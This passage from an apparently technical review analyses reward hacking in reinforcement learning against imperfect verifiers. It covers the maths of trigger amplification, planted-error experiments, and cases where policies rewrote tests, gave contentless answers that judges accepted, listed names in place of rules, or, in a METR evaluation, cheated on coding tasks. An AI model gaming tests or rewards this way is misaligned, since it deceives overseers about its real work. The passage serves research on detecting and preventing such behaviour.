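where $T'(0)$ is the curve's slope at a false-positive rate of zero. (If the verifier can accept some correct outputs without accepting any wrong ones, the limit is 100%.) The slope compares how readily the verifier accepts right and wrong outputs at its strictest thresholds. If *p* is 20%, a slope of 50 gives a limit of 93% and a slope of 2 gives 33%. Resampling until the score clears a rising threshold, known as rejection sampling, tends to the same limit.

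Small searches provide little information about that end of the curve. The gain from a second sample depends only on *p* and the area under the whole curve. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and produces the trigger once in 100,000 outputs. The verifier scores the trigger at 1, correct answers at 0.9 and all other errors at 0. The area under the curve is then 0.99998 out of a possible 1. The best of 100 samples is right 99.9% of the time, but the best of a million is almost always the trigger.

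Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a verifier's best-of-*n* accuracy tends to less than 100%, then observations up to any finite *n* cannot practically distinguish it from two other verifiers, one whose accuracy eventually falls to zero and one whose accuracy rises to 100%. If the ROC curve is concave, more samples never reduce accuracy, so the fall to zero cannot happen. But assuming concavity means assuming there is no top-scoring trigger, and the curve of one verifier they tested, Llama-3.2-3B, was not fully concave.

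The divergence also appeared with ordinary models, in runs with no planted trigger. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave nearly identical accuracy for up to three samples and then separated. Over the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small sample sizes but not at larger ones.

### KL budgets

The usual measure of distance in reinforcement learning is the KL divergence, $D(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$. Consider an event, such as an output that contains the trigger, whose probability is ε under the starting policy and *p* after training. Then

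$$D(\pi\|\pi_0) \;\ge\; p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which sorting outputs into coarser groups cannot increase the divergence. The groups here are outputs with the trigger and outputs without it. The full divergence equals the right-hand side plus the weighted sum of the divergences within each group, with weights *p* and 1 − *p*, and this sum can't be negative. It is zero, making the two sides equal, if training changes only how often the trigger appears and leaves the proportions within each group alone. The bound is therefore the smallest divergence that can produce a trigger rate of *p*, and the table gives it in nats.

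| Probability after training | Starting at 0.5% | Starting at 1 in 100,000 | Starting at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 5.06 | 7.37 |
| 90% | 4.44 | 10.04 | 14.18 |
| 100% | 5.30 | 11.51 | 16.12 |

In the running example, about 5.1 nats of optimization can make the trigger appear in half of all outputs, and about 11.5 nats can make it certain. The optimization needed to make a trigger certain grows only logarithmically with its rarity, so a trigger a hundred times rarer takes just 4.6 more nats.

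Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much KL divergence different kinds of optimization use. Their work predates the term RLVR and studied reward models. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and recorded the large model's score, which first rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the score followed $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-*n* and $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ for reinforcement learning.

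Best-of-*n* has a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 nats for *n* = 1,000 and 10 for *n* = 60,000, the largest search Gao and colleagues ran. The KL bound alone would allow policies with these divergences to produce the trigger in up to 57% and 90% of their outputs, respectively. But the best of 1,000 samples can contain the trigger at most 1% of the time, because best-of-*n* obeys the cap with *M* = *n*. A trained policy can have the same divergence without obeying that cap. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar improvement. They therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods, and note that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior while adding little KL divergence.

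Gao and colleagues' curves predict outcomes within one method. They fitted the best-of-*n* formula on data up to 6 nats, and it still held at 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But estimating α and β requires runs in which someone measures the true reward, so an audit of the starting policy's outputs isn't enough. Ordinary error estimates may still help. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal error on held-out data would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak support for this at *n* = 1,000.

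### What an average over prompts can hide

A reported KL divergence is usually an average over prompts. The average limits how often the policy can produce the trigger overall, but it doesn't show how the change is distributed across prompts. With an average of 0.5 nats, the policy could produce the trigger in 6.4% of its outputs on every prompt, or it could produce the trigger every time on 4.3% of prompts and not change on the rest. In the second case, a developer who looked at a few dozen prompts might see nothing unusual.

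Errors that are already common on a few prompts take even less optimization to amplify. Suppose the audited mass of 0.5% comes entirely from 2.5% of the prompts, and one in five outputs on each of those prompts is an accepted error. Making those errors certain takes 1.6 nats on each affected prompt, or 0.04 nats averaged over all prompts. The policy would then always be wrong on those prompts, and the mass of accepted errors would rise fivefold to 2.5%.

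The unit also matters, because training logs often give the divergence per token, and 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token output.

### Penalties and recipes without them

Training algorithms that control KL divergence usually subtract a penalty of β times the divergence from the reward, rather than setting a fixed budget. (This β is unrelated to the one in the curves above.) Under the penalty, the best policy must do at least as well as the starting policy, which has zero divergence. Since a reward between 0 and 1 can rise by at most 1, the best policy's divergence is at most 1/β. A coefficient of 0.04 thus allows up to 25 nats, more than twice the divergence needed to make a trigger certain to appear. Keeping the limit below 5.1 nats would take a coefficient of about 0.2. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, its effect on the true score resembled that of stopping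 the run early, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The exact optimum differs from the starting policy much less than 1/β suggests. It multiplies the probability of every accepted output on a prompt by the same factor, which never exceeds 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of the starting policy's outputs that the verifier accepts on that prompt. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the penalty shrinks toward zero, this optimum tends to the starting policy restricted to accepted outputs, which is what rejection sampling produces. If the starting policy solves a prompt 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 0.5% of its errors, no output would become more than 1.7 times likelier. The false-positive mass would rise from 0.2% to 0.33%, and the trigger would stay rare. If training always reached this optimum, auditing the starting policy's outputs on each prompt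 would be enough to predict the result. The worst prompts would be those that the starting policy never solves, because every accepted output there is wrong.

Actual training samples a few outputs per prompt and updates parameters that all prompts share, so it is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. If the penalty is zero, the optimum is no longer unique, because any policy whose outputs are all accepted earns the full reward, whether it solves the problems or produces the trigger wherever the verifier accepts it.

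Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning experiments except those that studied it. Zhang trained with GRPO for 400 steps without a penalty or a reference policy, so none of the bounds limited how far the policy could move. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was still at its long-run level within the first steps. It then stayed flat in two of the three model families and declined in the third.

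## When can a policy learn to produce a false positive?

Zhang's runs show that training can fail to lead a policy to an error the verifier accepts, even when such an error exists and the policy is free to move toward it. Whether training leads there depends on four further conditions.

### What a trigger needs

A policy can learn to produce a false positive only if it samples the trigger. With 256 outputs per step, a trigger that occurs once in 1,000 outputs first appears after about four steps on average, compared with about 390 steps for the trigger in the running example.

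A policy can learn to produce a trigger only if the verifier accepts the trigger more often than the policy's other outputs. If the verifier accepts *k* of the *G* outputs in a group, GRPO gives each accepted output an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each rejected one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. On average, a trigger that passes 90% of the time becomes more likely on prompts where the policy's other outputs pass 20% of the time, and less likely where they pass 95% of the time.

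A policy can learn to trigger a false positive only if the same trigger works on many prompts. Egashira and colleagues gave their models new problems at every step, so updates could add up only if the same behavior earned reward on different problems. The word "Solution" can earn reward on many problems when the judge is weak. A wrong program that passes the three tests of one MBPP task will usually earn no reward on another task, which may partly explain why the share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones stayed flat in Zhang's runs.

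The trigger also has to keep earning more reward than honest work, whose success rate normally rises during training. A trigger that passes half the time raises the reward of a policy that solves 20% of its problems but lowers the reward of one that solves 80%. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of policies that could overwrite their own evaluator. Early attempts failed and became rarer, and later ones succeeded most readily where reward from honest work was scarce. If a policy can add the trigger without spoiling its answer, the trigger does not have to earn more than honest work.

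### How fast a rewarded behavior grows

Suppose that on every prompt a policy either produces the trigger, with probability *p*, or makes an honest attempt. The verifier accepts a share *a* of the triggered outputs and a share *b* of the honest ones. In an idealized update, the new policy maximizes the expected reward minus 1/η times its KL divergence from the current policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the solution, which multiplies the probability of each behavior by the exponential of η times its reward and then rescales. The rescaling cancels in the odds, so after *t* steps

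$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \eta\,(a-b)\,t$$

The log-odds of the trigger rise by the same amount at every step as long as *a* exceeds *b*. With *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.6 and η = 0.1, a trigger that starts in one of every 1,000 outputs appears in half of them after 230 steps. A trigger that starts in one of every 100,000 takes 384 steps, only 1.7 times as long, and appears in fewer than 1% of outputs for the first 230 steps. The formula uses exact averages over all possible outputs, including those the policy never samples. In a real run, the policy must also sample the trigger, which takes 100 times longer on average for the rarer one.

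GRPO departs from the ideal in two ways. Rad and colleagues analyse a simple policy with one adjustable score for each behavior. Applied to the trigger and the honest attempt, their equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta\,p(1-p)\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) slows the start, because a rare behavior contributes little to the average update. If honest attempts pass 60% of the time, σ stays near 0.5 and the rarer trigger now takes about 100 times as long as the commoner one. If honest attempts never pass, σ is tiny while the trigger is rare. Dividing by it enlarges the update, and the rarer trigger takes only about ten times as long. Normalization therefore helps a rare trigger most on prompts that the policy cannot solve. A language model shares its parameters between behaviors and prompts, so none of these ratios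 is a forecast for a real run.

Clipping matters less. Rad and colleagues find that with small steps it does not change the leading term of the dynamics.

In the two-behavior model, a KL penalty toward the starting policy limits the rise in log-odds to (*a* − *b*)/β. With *a* − *b* = 0.3, a coefficient β of 0.04 would hold the rarer trigger at 1.8% of outputs, while 0.02 would let it reach 97%. The previous section's single-prompt optimum kept the trigger rare at any coefficient because it could raise the probability of successful honest attempts without also raising that of failed ones. The two-behavior model assumes that training cannot separate the two kinds of attempt.

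### Random errors and Youden's index

Rad and colleagues mainly use their equations to study random errors. They compare correct outputs with wrong ones instead of honest attempts with triggers. The reward gap is then Youden's index, *J*, which is the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Writing *w* for the probability of a wrong output, they obtain

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

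In this model, the share of wrong outputs falls toward zero if *J* is positive, stays the same if *J* is zero and rises toward one if *J* is negative. Noise that leaves *J* positive slows learning but doesn't change the final result. When *J* is positive, the wrong outputs also become more evenly distributed over time, so no particular error comes to dominate.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks and randomly flipped the verdicts of a test suite. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 steps, it solved 20.8% with no flips, 13.4% with *J* = 0, and 0.16% with *J* = −0.1. At *J* = 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up.

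Zhang cites this theory to explain the flat share of wrong programs, since a test suite that passes some wrong programs has a positive *J* as long as it passes right programs more often. But *J*, like the natural false-positive rate, depends on an average over all wrong outputs. In the running example, *J* is 0.995 before training and still 0.1 for a policy that always produces the trigger. It never becomes negative, even though the trigger earns more reward than honest attempts that succeed 60% of the time.

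### Planted errors in arithmetic training

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors directly. Their problems were sums and differences of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could compute the oracle reward of every output. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and sampled four outputs per problem. They introduced one kind of error at a time into an otherwise correct verifier and measured the share of correct answers on 500 new problems.

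| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% | Delay |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
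| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, the oracle reward lags behind that of a run with a correct verifier but ends near it. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The same pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, across three random seeds, and in shorter runs with OLMo3-32B.

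The models plateaued once the verifier accepted nearly every output, because most groups then contributed nothing to the update. The models had learned something by then, though perhaps less than the table suggests, since the untrained Qwen model already answered 53.3% of the problems correctly when sampled less randomly.

The two trigger words had different effects because models learned a different behavior with each. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and then made up its output. The verifier accepted every correct answer in both cases, so *J* could not fall below zero. According to the theory for random errors, accuracy should never have declined, but with "python" it fell almost to zero.

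### Which triggers grow

Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage to predict the outcome from the starting policy. It is the average advantage, computed from the oracle reward, of the outputs that contain the trigger. It is positive if these outputs tend to be better than the rest of their group.

They measured this for three-word phrases with a frequency between 5% and 15% in 10,240 outputs from the untrained OLMo3-7B. They then trained a separate model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. In each run, the verifier accepted any output containing that run's phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the results.

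| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, even the rarer ones, spread along with correct work and led to a plateau. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by", a phrase from its instructions, ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out and barely harmed training.

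Rad and colleagues' equations may explain why these phrases disappeared even though the verifier accepted every output that contained them. They show that when several behaviors earn the same reward, GRPO favors the one that starts out most common. Rad and colleagues apply this to different ways of being right, but the verifier also gives correct answers and accepted errors the same reward. Correct answers can therefore displace a harmful trigger simply because they were more common initially. This fits the simulations by Moya and colleagues, in which the outcome depended on how common accepted errors were at the start.

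"Rare" here means about one output in 20, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a trigger thousands of times rarer, such as the one in the running example. Its rule for harmful triggers also may not hold if the policy hardly ever solves the problems.

The effect of a verifier error can also depend on the starting model. Accepting answers close to the true one led to a plateau in both base models. With the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it led to collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, a relative error of 0.0001. Egashira and colleagues think this happened because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them encouraged no further improvement.

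### Partial acceptance and occasional correct rewards

A trigger becomes much less harmful if it sometimes fails. When the verifier accepted outputs with "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower than with a correct verifier but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's oracle reward fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than normal.

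Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from the oracle reward, so it doesn't depend on how often the verifier accepts the trigger. The two-behavior model explains the result better. Honest accuracy starts near 20% and can soon pass 50%, after which the trigger earns less reward than answering honestly. The recovery at 80% may occur because the trigger sometimes fails. A correct answer would then still earn more on average than a wrong one containing the trigger, which leaves some pressure toward correct answers.

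Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier at one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays. With "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct verifier at every second step.

In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1. Since the flawed verifier then accepted everything, the training steps that used it had almost no effect, and the steps with the correct verifier determined what the models learned.

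### Errors that some policies never exploit

Some triggers are hard for a policy to learn to produce. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept any output whose length fell within an interval, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. The rate rose higher when the interval was wide, or when it was around the length that outputs also reached under a correct verifier.

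Earlier training can determine whether a policy samples an exploit at all. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models a puzzle in which they combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it may edit both. It can solve the puzzle, or it can use either of two exploits that work on every puzzle: changing the target to something easier, or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

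Of eight instruction-tuned models trained with GRPO on the test result alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzles. The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning on those six, but first fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, so an audit of their outputs would have found very little. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning they began to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%. However, Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models remained below 20%.

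The models also learned different exploits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples of cheating from o4-mini, changed the target to match an expression it could compute. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test instead. As cheating became more common, some models stopped improving at the puzzles and others got worse.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples in a fine-tuning set fixed at 2,000 examples. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, and the share affected only how soon it got there. The two-behavior model predicts this result for different starting frequencies. Qwen2.5-3B fit the prediction less closely, as its cheating rate leveled off near 19% with the smallest share and around 50% with the larger ones.

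*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzle and a set of demonstrations, 10% of which showed cheating. Training on the test result alone again quickly led to exploitation. Adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, kept cheating to a minimum and made accuracy nearly match that from training on the oracle reward.

With model judges, the evidence comes from planted biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, using a judge that scored each response against a list of criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 if the response contained a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular format. The bonus is only part of the reward, so responses that earn it are not strictly false positives, but the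 policy still has to find the feature and learn to repeat it.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. The policy never did so for blessings in the instruction-following task or for the format in the health task. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare there and that the policy might have found them in much longer runs.

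When exploitation began depended on whether the feature tended to accompany good responses. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began exploiting it after step 450 on both tasks. The favored words were about equally common in both groups, and the policy began exploiting them around step 100. This pattern resembles the role of conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments, but the evidence comes from six runs with one model.

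A feature did not always spread quickly once the policy had found it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time but the format only 66% of the time. In the instruction-following run that rewarded the format, the share of high-scoring responses that used it took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus did not speed this up.

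## What happened when policies were trained against verifiers that looked accurate?

Researchers planted most of the errors in the experiments above, so those experiments show how training responds to a known flaw, but not whether verifiers in ordinary use have flaws that training will exploit. In the cases below, the verifiers' errors were not planted. Moya and colleagues describe the signature of reward hacking as average reward rising while performance on the intended task declines, so most of the studies below compared the training reward with an estimate of the oracle reward.

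### Judges that accepted answers without content

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones, such as 45° when the reference answer is π/4. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tried to recover these answers with a hybrid verifier that uses a small language model to judge only the answers a rule-based checker rejects.

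To measure accuracy on ordinary outputs, the researchers sampled answers to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label them. On 1,000 of these answers, GPT-4o and human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then fine-tuned the small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's. On the answers the rules had rejected, its average precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its average recall (the share of right answers it accepts) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

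These figures look poor because the rules have already accepted the easy correct answers, so most of the remaining answers are wrong. On DeepscaleR, the problem set later used for training, random guessing had a precision of 0.07, which suggests that only about 7% of the remaining answers were correct. If so, the small model's precision and recall there imply that it accepted roughly 2% of wrong answers, both before and after fine-tuning.

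Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR with GRPO and no KL penalty, using batches of 1,024 problems and eight outputs per problem. They estimated the oracle reward at each saved checkpoint by having GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 randomly chosen training problems. The table compares three verifiers. Precision and recall are for the complete verifier on ordinary DeepscaleR answers, and the benchmark score is the average over six mathematics tests at the run's best checkpoint.

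| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Best benchmark score | Training and oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | 55.0 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then original 1.5B model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 57.3 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then fine-tuned 1.5B model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 55.6 | Parted near iteration 450 |

A developer would have had little reason to distrust the third verifier. It recovered the largest share of correct answers, and its precision was only 0.3 percentage points below that of the second. For most of the run, its training reward agreed with the oracle. Then the training reward surged, benchmark accuracy fell and training eventually collapsed. If each iteration used one full batch, the policy had by then produced about 3.7 million outputs, far more than anyone would label in an audit.

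The policy had learned to answer with either a single symbol or a long string of meaningless characters. In one example, it answered with a lone bracket when the reference answer was 0.3. In its written reasoning, the verifier treated the bracket as a set containing 0.3, in effect copying the missing number from the reference answer. It then judged the answer correct on the grounds that a set with one number is equivalent to that number.

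The researchers then tried 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on about 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of answers made of empty symbols, up from 23.6% before fine-tuning, and 35.0% of those that opened with an assurance of correctness, up from 21.7%. But it accepted only 10.6% of gibberish answers, down from 20.8%. The original verifier had many of the same weaknesses and was about twice as likely to accept gibberish, yet its training reward never diverged from the oracle reward. Since the training reward rose when the policy switched to empty answers, the fine-tuned verifier must have accepted those answers more often than the policy's real attempts. They were probably more effective than most of the researchers' examples.

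Verifiers that return a verdict without writing reasoning did much better. One such verifier, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of answers in any of the six main attack categories. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy against a verifier of this type and saw no reward hacking.

Zhao and colleagues ran into the same problem with a judge nearly fifty times larger. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the web, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each output with a reference answer. The policy made one pass over the data and produced four outputs per question, or 120,000 in total. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence surged. The run's KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.01, which by the earlier bound allows up to 100 nats, far more than is needed to produce a trigger.

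The trained policy answered 94.26% of 5,000 separate questions with only the same stock opening phrase. Nearly all its other outputs were similar phrases that announced a solution without giving one. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. Zhao and colleagues plot response length and KL divergence for the run but not oracle reward, so the exact step at which the judge's reward diverged from the oracle reward is unknown.

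They investigated the judge because of this collapse. On 2,500 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written to ordinary questions, the judge's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.89, and on 500 of the questions its kappa with human annotators was 0.88. They then gave the judge ten contentless responses to questions from five benchmarks. The table compares this judge with four others.

| Judge | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with humans | Average acceptance of contentless responses | Highest acceptance |
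|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | (same model) | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Agreement with humans on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of the figures in the last two columns. The 72B judge agrees with humans almost as well as GPT-4o does, but accepts contentless responses more than four times as often. The smaller Qwen model agrees with humans less well but is much harder to fool. Within the Qwen family, acceptance was lowest for the smallest model, which was also nearly useless as a judge (kappa 0.10). Acceptance rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

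Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. As a partial test, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. The 72B model's average acceptance rate for contentless responses fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions. This explanation is therefore at best incomplete. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's overall acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

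Huang and colleagues showed their fine-tuned verifier the problem as well as the two answers, but gave the original model only the answers, so either the fine-tuning or the longer prompt could explain the difference in their results. Fine-tuning does not always make a judge easier to fool. Other researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 judgments of ordinary answers, and the resulting model, Multi-sub RM, accepted far fewer contentless responses than the original. Zhao and colleagues reduced acceptance further by adding contentless openings to such training data.

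GPT-4o's own weakness may have made the oracle reward in the first experiment too high. If GPT-4o accepted some of the policy's empty answers, the true gap was wider than the measured one.

Chance may also have contributed to the difference between runs. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against a yes-or-no judge on MATH collapsed for five of ten random seeds, mostly into empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. All ten runs had the same judge and starting policy, and therefore the same natural false-positive rate, so nobody could have used that rate to predict which runs would fail.

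### Verifiers that tested less than the task required

The judges above sometimes misjudged whether two answers matched. A deterministic checker can avoid such mistakes but still reward the wrong behavior if it checks only part of what the task requires. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the submitted rule to the same trains and tests whether it labels each one correctly.

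A model can pass this test by listing the eastbound trains by name. The list labels those trains correctly but gives no rule for classifying a new one. To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues built a second checker that renames all the trains and cars before applying the model's answer. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second is a false positive.

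The accuracy of the original checker depends heavily on which models supply the answers. Helff and colleagues found no such false positives from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which they class as models without RLVR training. An audit using only these models' outputs would have put the rate of this error at zero. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, regularly produced lists. Across all models tested, Helff and colleagues counted 40 lists in the benchmark's ten easiest levels and 458 in its ten hardest. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

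These comparisons alone do not show that training against the checker caused the behavior, because the models also differ in ability and in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model with the published training procedure for Olmo 3, changing only the verifier. The gap between the two checkers' rewards stayed near zero when the model was trained with the renaming checker, but with the original checker it opened partway through training and kept widening. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gap began at about step 250 and was 3.5 points out of 10 at step 500.

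This experiment isolates the verifier's role better than the one by Huang and colleagues because only the verifier differed between the runs. The exploit also meets the condition that a trigger should work on many prompts, since copying a puzzle's names and labels into a list works every time, even though they are new in each puzzle. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a single benchmark and don't know whether the same behavior would arise in other kinds of reasoning.

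Some of the lists were harder to recognize than others. GPT-5-mini named the trains, while GPT-5 wrote something that looked like a rule but named a specific car in each condition. Helff and colleagues suggest that training pressure may encourage models to conceal the exploit. A simpler possible explanation is that the task asks for a rule. Either way, an auditor who skimmed the answers could easily miss a list like GPT-5's.

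Checks can also be incomplete when a judge scores a response against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. Earlier, Wang and colleagues planted biases in such a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead used unmodified judges of different strengths to train policies on medical and scientific questions. They evaluated the responses with a panel of three frontier models from different families, to make the results less dependent on any one evaluator's faults.

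According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak judge's false-positive rate against the panel was 10.3% on medical criteria and 19.8% on scientific ones, with false-negative rates of 6.8% and 4.4%. This judge looked less accurate than the others in this section, but a developer might still have accepted a medical judge that wrongly credits one in ten unmet criteria. During training, the policies' rewards rose substantially under the weak judges, but the panel did not confirm the gains. Of the medical criteria that the weak judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%, a trend that did not appear with a strong judge.

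The 65% is not directly comparable with the 10.3% false-positive rate, because it is a share of newly credited criteria and the false-positive rate is a share of unmet ones. The share of new credits that are wrong can also rise without any increase in wrong credits. If the judge first credits 39 criteria wrongly and 61 correctly, and later 39 wrongly and 21 correctly, the wrong share rises from 39% to 65% because there are fewer genuine improvements. However, Mahmoud and colleagues report that exploitation itself also grew during training.

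The verifiers here mostly gave wrong credit to responses that met only one part of a criterion with several parts, implied something the criterion required them to state, or covered roughly the right topic. The policies did not collapse into empty text. Their wrongly credited responses look like ordinary imperfect answers, so an audit would very likely contain some of them, but it could still miss how common they would become.

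Replacing the weak judge with a stronger one reduced exploitation but did not fix a problem in the rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts, even though judges with the rubric preferred the trained one. The trained policy had improved mainly on criteria for completeness and the presence of certain content, while its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. A false-positive rate measured against the rubric would not reflect these losses, because a response could meet every listed criterion and still be worse.

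### Cheating in an evaluation

Benchmarks also use verifiers to decide whether a model has completed a task. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested the finished model and did not train it against the tasks, but the evaluation shows how much a strong model's score can depend on false positives.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised it to more than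 270 hours.

R&D World reports that METR also tried discarding the attempts that involved cheating. This removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

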